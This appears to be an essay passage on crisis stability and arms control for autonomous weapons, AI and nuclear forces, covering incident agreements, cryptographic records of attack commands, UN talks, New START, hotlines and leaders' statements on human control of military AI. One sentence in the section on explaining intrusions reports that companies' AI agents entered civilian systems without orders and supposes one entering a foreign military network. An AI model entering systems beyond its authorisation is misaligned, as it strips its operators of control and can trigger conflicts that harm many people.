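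Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. It would give militaries a forum for sharing information about deploying systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing American and Chinese talks about incidents at sea. If a malfunction caused a clash between drones, officers could use the forum to tell the other side.

The 1972 agreement was easy to check because it regulated behaviour that the other side could see and photograph. An agreement on drones could also regulate observable behaviour, perhaps by requiring them to broadcast an identifying signal or forbidding them to fly an attack pattern towards a crewed ship, so neither side would have to show its software. But a drone can't use common sense in an unusual situation as a captain can, and will respond only as its software allows. Each military would therefore have to build the rules into its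 weapons and accept that an enemy might exploit them. A state could also call a deliberate attack a malfunction, so the annual meetings would be useful only if officers brought evidence.

### Checking whether a person gave the order

A ban on autonomous weapons would remove the source of the problem, but it is much harder to check than a separation rule. Altmann and Sauer compare autonomous weapons with nuclear ones, which need special ores, centrifuges and high-speed fuses that inspectors can look for. Most parts of an autonomous weapon are ordinary civilian products, and the only difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be software, which the owner could change after an inspection.

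Altmann and Sauer therefore propose that each military keep a record of every attack, including what the sensors showed and the command that a person gave. If another state later suspects that a weapon attacked without a human command, investigators could ask for the record to check.

Cryptography can make such records hard to fake. When an attack takes place, a computer calculates a short code from the recording, and the military deposits the code with an international body. The body would learn nothing about the recording from the code, but changing a single frame would produce a different code, so investigators could later confirm that nobody had edited the file. They could examine a random sample of attacks rather than every one. If a military carried out 200 attacks, ten of them without a human command, a sample of 20 would have about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of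 the ten, and a sample of 40 would have about a 90 per cent chance.

The method has serious limits. A military could fake the operator's command at the time of the attack, before depositing the code, or report fewer attacks than it made. Even a genuine command proves only that somebody pressed a button, perhaps with three seconds to think. Opening the records would also reveal tactics and sensor quality, which no state at war would want. Investigators would arrive weeks after the fighting, so the records would do little to stop a clash between two swarms from escalating. The main benefit would come earlier, because a military that has to produce records must design its weapons to wait for a command.

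### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Most governments support negotiations. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers (Excélsior, *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*). China says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, a position that a French specialist called calculated ambiguity.

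The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The members last adopted a new protocol in 2003. Before their review conference in November 2026, a Peruvian diplomat proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, ending in a draft protocol by 2028. Excélsior reports that the United States preferred a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

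The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

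Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might miss much of the danger to crisis stability. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons exists mainly to protect people from indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would not cover two swarms of uncrewed boats that destroy each other. A ban on unpredictable weapons might, but only if governments agreed that a weapon that is predictable in tests can become unpredictable when it meets an enemy's weapon.

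### Counting what the other side has

Notification, data exchange and inspections reduce the mistakes that secrecy causes. The simplest measure is to give warning before a missile test. Since 1988 an agreement has required Washington and Moscow to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. This takes little effort and anyone with a radar can check it, but the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 showed that a notice is useless if it does not reach the radar operators. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement, but it covers only ballistic missiles, so it did not apply when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately.

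New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, went much further. From 2011 it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads (counting each bomber as one) on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads.

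This system stopped working before New START expired in February 2026. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that no successor framework involving China has been agreed.

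Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads each missile carries. If a country has 100 missiles that can each carry one to three warheads, its rival has to allow for anything from 100 to 300 warheads.

American officials want China in the next treaty (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). China objects that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. It also has a military reason to refuse, because openness does more harm to a country that relies on hiding its weapons. If an inspection revealed which of China's 320 desert silos were loaded, an attack could destroy most of the silo missiles that would otherwise survive.

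China could avoid this by declaring only the total number of missiles in its silos and letting inspectors open ten silos they chose at random, but it has not agreed to do so. If 100 of the 320 silos were loaded, inspectors would find about three missiles on average. A sample of ten could expose a very large lie without revealing where most of the missiles were, and China could move missiles between silos afterwards.

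Inspectors would have even more trouble with the arsenals Gubrud imagined. They can visit a factory and estimate how many drones it makes in a month, but they can't tell how good next month's software will be. Inspections may still help avert a preventive war if they make a rival less afraid of a secret build-up.

### Explaining or disowning an intrusion

Spyware in a nuclear command system looks much like preparation for sabotage, so one remedy is a pledge to stay out of such systems altogether. The United States, Russia and China have no such public agreement. A state that kept the pledge would lose intelligence about whether its rival was preparing to attack. It would also need to know which networks were off limits, and its rival might not want to identify them, because the list would help a state that planned to break the pledge.

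India and Pakistan accepted a similar risk with physical sites. They promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. But the lists cover civilian plants and facilities that both sides largely know about already, so exchanging them is much easier than exchanging lists of command networks would be.

The closest precedent for a pledge about hacking is from 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack the other to steal business secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American firms around that time, though the decline had begun earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Companies that looked for intrusions could at least partly check compliance with that pledge. A pledge not to hack nuclear command systems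 would be harder to check, because both sides would keep their discoveries secret and a careful intruder might never be found.

Hotlines help after a discovery. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban crisis had shown that a message between the leaders could take half a day. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Americans used it to explain an ambiguous military move, telling Moscow that carrier aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. In 2013 the two governments added a link for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election.

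A denial alone is weak evidence, since a guilty state would also deny the intrusion. An explanation is more convincing if it requires the sender to give something up. If A tells B where every copy of its program is and how to remove it, A loses its access. In the earlier example, finding the software at a submarine base raised B's estimate of the probability of an attack from 10 to 18 per cent. Suppose A would give such help half the time if it were only spying, and 5 per cent of the time if it were about to attack. If A helps, B's estimate falls to about 2 per cent. If A refuses, it rises to 29 per cent. Even if A helped, B would still have to worry that A had kept a copy.

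In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The channel could be valuable if an AI agent entered a foreign military network without orders, as companies' agents had entered civilian systems that summer. A government could use it to disown the intrusion before the victim found it, but only if that government knew of the intrusion and was willing to admit that it had lost control. The channel has no public record of use in a military crisis.

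### What leaders have said about AI and nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. He notes that Britain and France have made similar commitments, but he does not list Russia among such states. About sixty countries have also endorsed a broader American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. None of these statements is a treaty or provides for inspections. The 2024 statement requires little change from either government, since neither wanted to hand launch decisions to a machine, and it leaves both free to use AI for warning and advice.

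Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of all three leaders. Beforehand, the South China Morning Post reported that they might discuss AI in critical weapons systems. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian security analyst, thought it inadvisable to discuss the topic there, according to Lenta.ru's *Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили* (2026).

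The joint *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by the White House, repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

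Accounts differ on what the leaders said about AI. Ozimek lists the declaration's main points as UN reform, fuel supplies, nuclear risks and the immunity of state officials. Gulf News adds that the leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI, among other issues. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026), Putin said the three had discussed threats from AI, but AI is not among the topics he mentions in Sputnik's *International Security Largely Depends on Russia, China, US* (2026).

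The most specific claim came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The day after the separate meeting between Trump and Xi, he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The quoted passage presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions. Trump's own summary was that they had agreed guardrails were good.

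Bessent's version would presumably cover a nuclear launch, since that is a major military action, but neither he nor Xinhua mentioned nuclear weapons in the words quoted. His version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, but weaker because it rests on one official's television interview. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so no one can yet say what would count as breaking it.

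### When nobody answers the phone

Sceptics argue that such measures work in quiet times but fail when countries need them most. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach anyone in authority in Beijing for hours. In August 2022 China suspended military talks on maritime safety in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Six months later, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. New START's inspections ended for good during the worst period in US-Russian relations for decades.

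This objection matters because most of the risk lies in a few severe crises. Suppose there are nine mild crises, each with a 1 per cent chance of war, and one severe crisis with a 30 per cent chance. A measure that cuts the chance of war by 40 per cent in only the mild crises reduces the expected number of wars by 9 per cent. The same cut in only the severe crisis reduces it by 31 per cent.

Rules for safe encounters between ships and aircraft may also encourage risk-taking. Chinese officials have reportedly compared them to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. In their view, the real problem is American ships and aircraft operating near China's coast, and the rules would make these operations easier to continue.

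But some channels have worked during fighting. On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes between India and Pakistan, the two armies' heads of operations agreed by telephone to stop firing. American officials had been pressing both governments, so the call may only have settled the details, but the officers knew whom to call and the other side answered. Failures are also easier to see than successes, because a commander who keeps his distance under an agreement causes no incident for historians to study.

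The objection applies best to measures that need the other side's cooperation, since a suspicious government can ignore a hotline, expel inspectors or withhold data. A country doesn't need a treaty to wait out an alarm, build a safer command post or stop its drones from firing first. A rival can't undo these measures, and they keep working when relations collapse. They cost money and give up some military advantage, which may be why governments often prefer a declaration.

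### A security system that rivals share

Gubrud did not think that measures to buy time or remove ambiguity would be enough. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he concluded that the only lasting solution was for the major powers to build a shared security system and stop preparing to fight each other. As long as rival militaries remain, each still has to consider what the other could do in an hour, and faster weapons will keep making that more dangerous.

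An accident in February 2009 illustrates his point. A British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided underwater in the Atlantic. Neither country suspected an attack, although each could destroy much of the other. Because p was practically zero, it hardly mattered how vulnerable the submarines were or how little anyone knew at first. If one of them had been Russian, the other government might have feared that somebody was hunting its deterrent.

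But Britain and France reached this point through two world wars against a common enemy and decades of alliance, and rivals cannot build such a relationship during a crisis. Trying to create a shared system would also be dangerous. The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed largely over the order of the steps. The United States would not give up its bombs before inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the United States had bombs. Any new system would face the same problem, since whoever disarmed first would be exposed until the others followed. Someone would also have to control the system's forces, and states that distrusted that authority would have a reason to hide weapons.

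Gubrud's claim that nothing less than a shared security system would suffice also seems too strong. The superpowers never had one, yet they survived four decades of confrontation with the help of submarines, hotlines, rules at sea and a good deal of luck. Gubrud would answer that his argument was about faster and more secret weapons than theirs. Even so, he later joined the committee that Altmann and Sauer belong to, and in 2013 he and Altmann worked out how states could check compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons. He evidently came to think a partial measure was worth having while the rival militaries remained.
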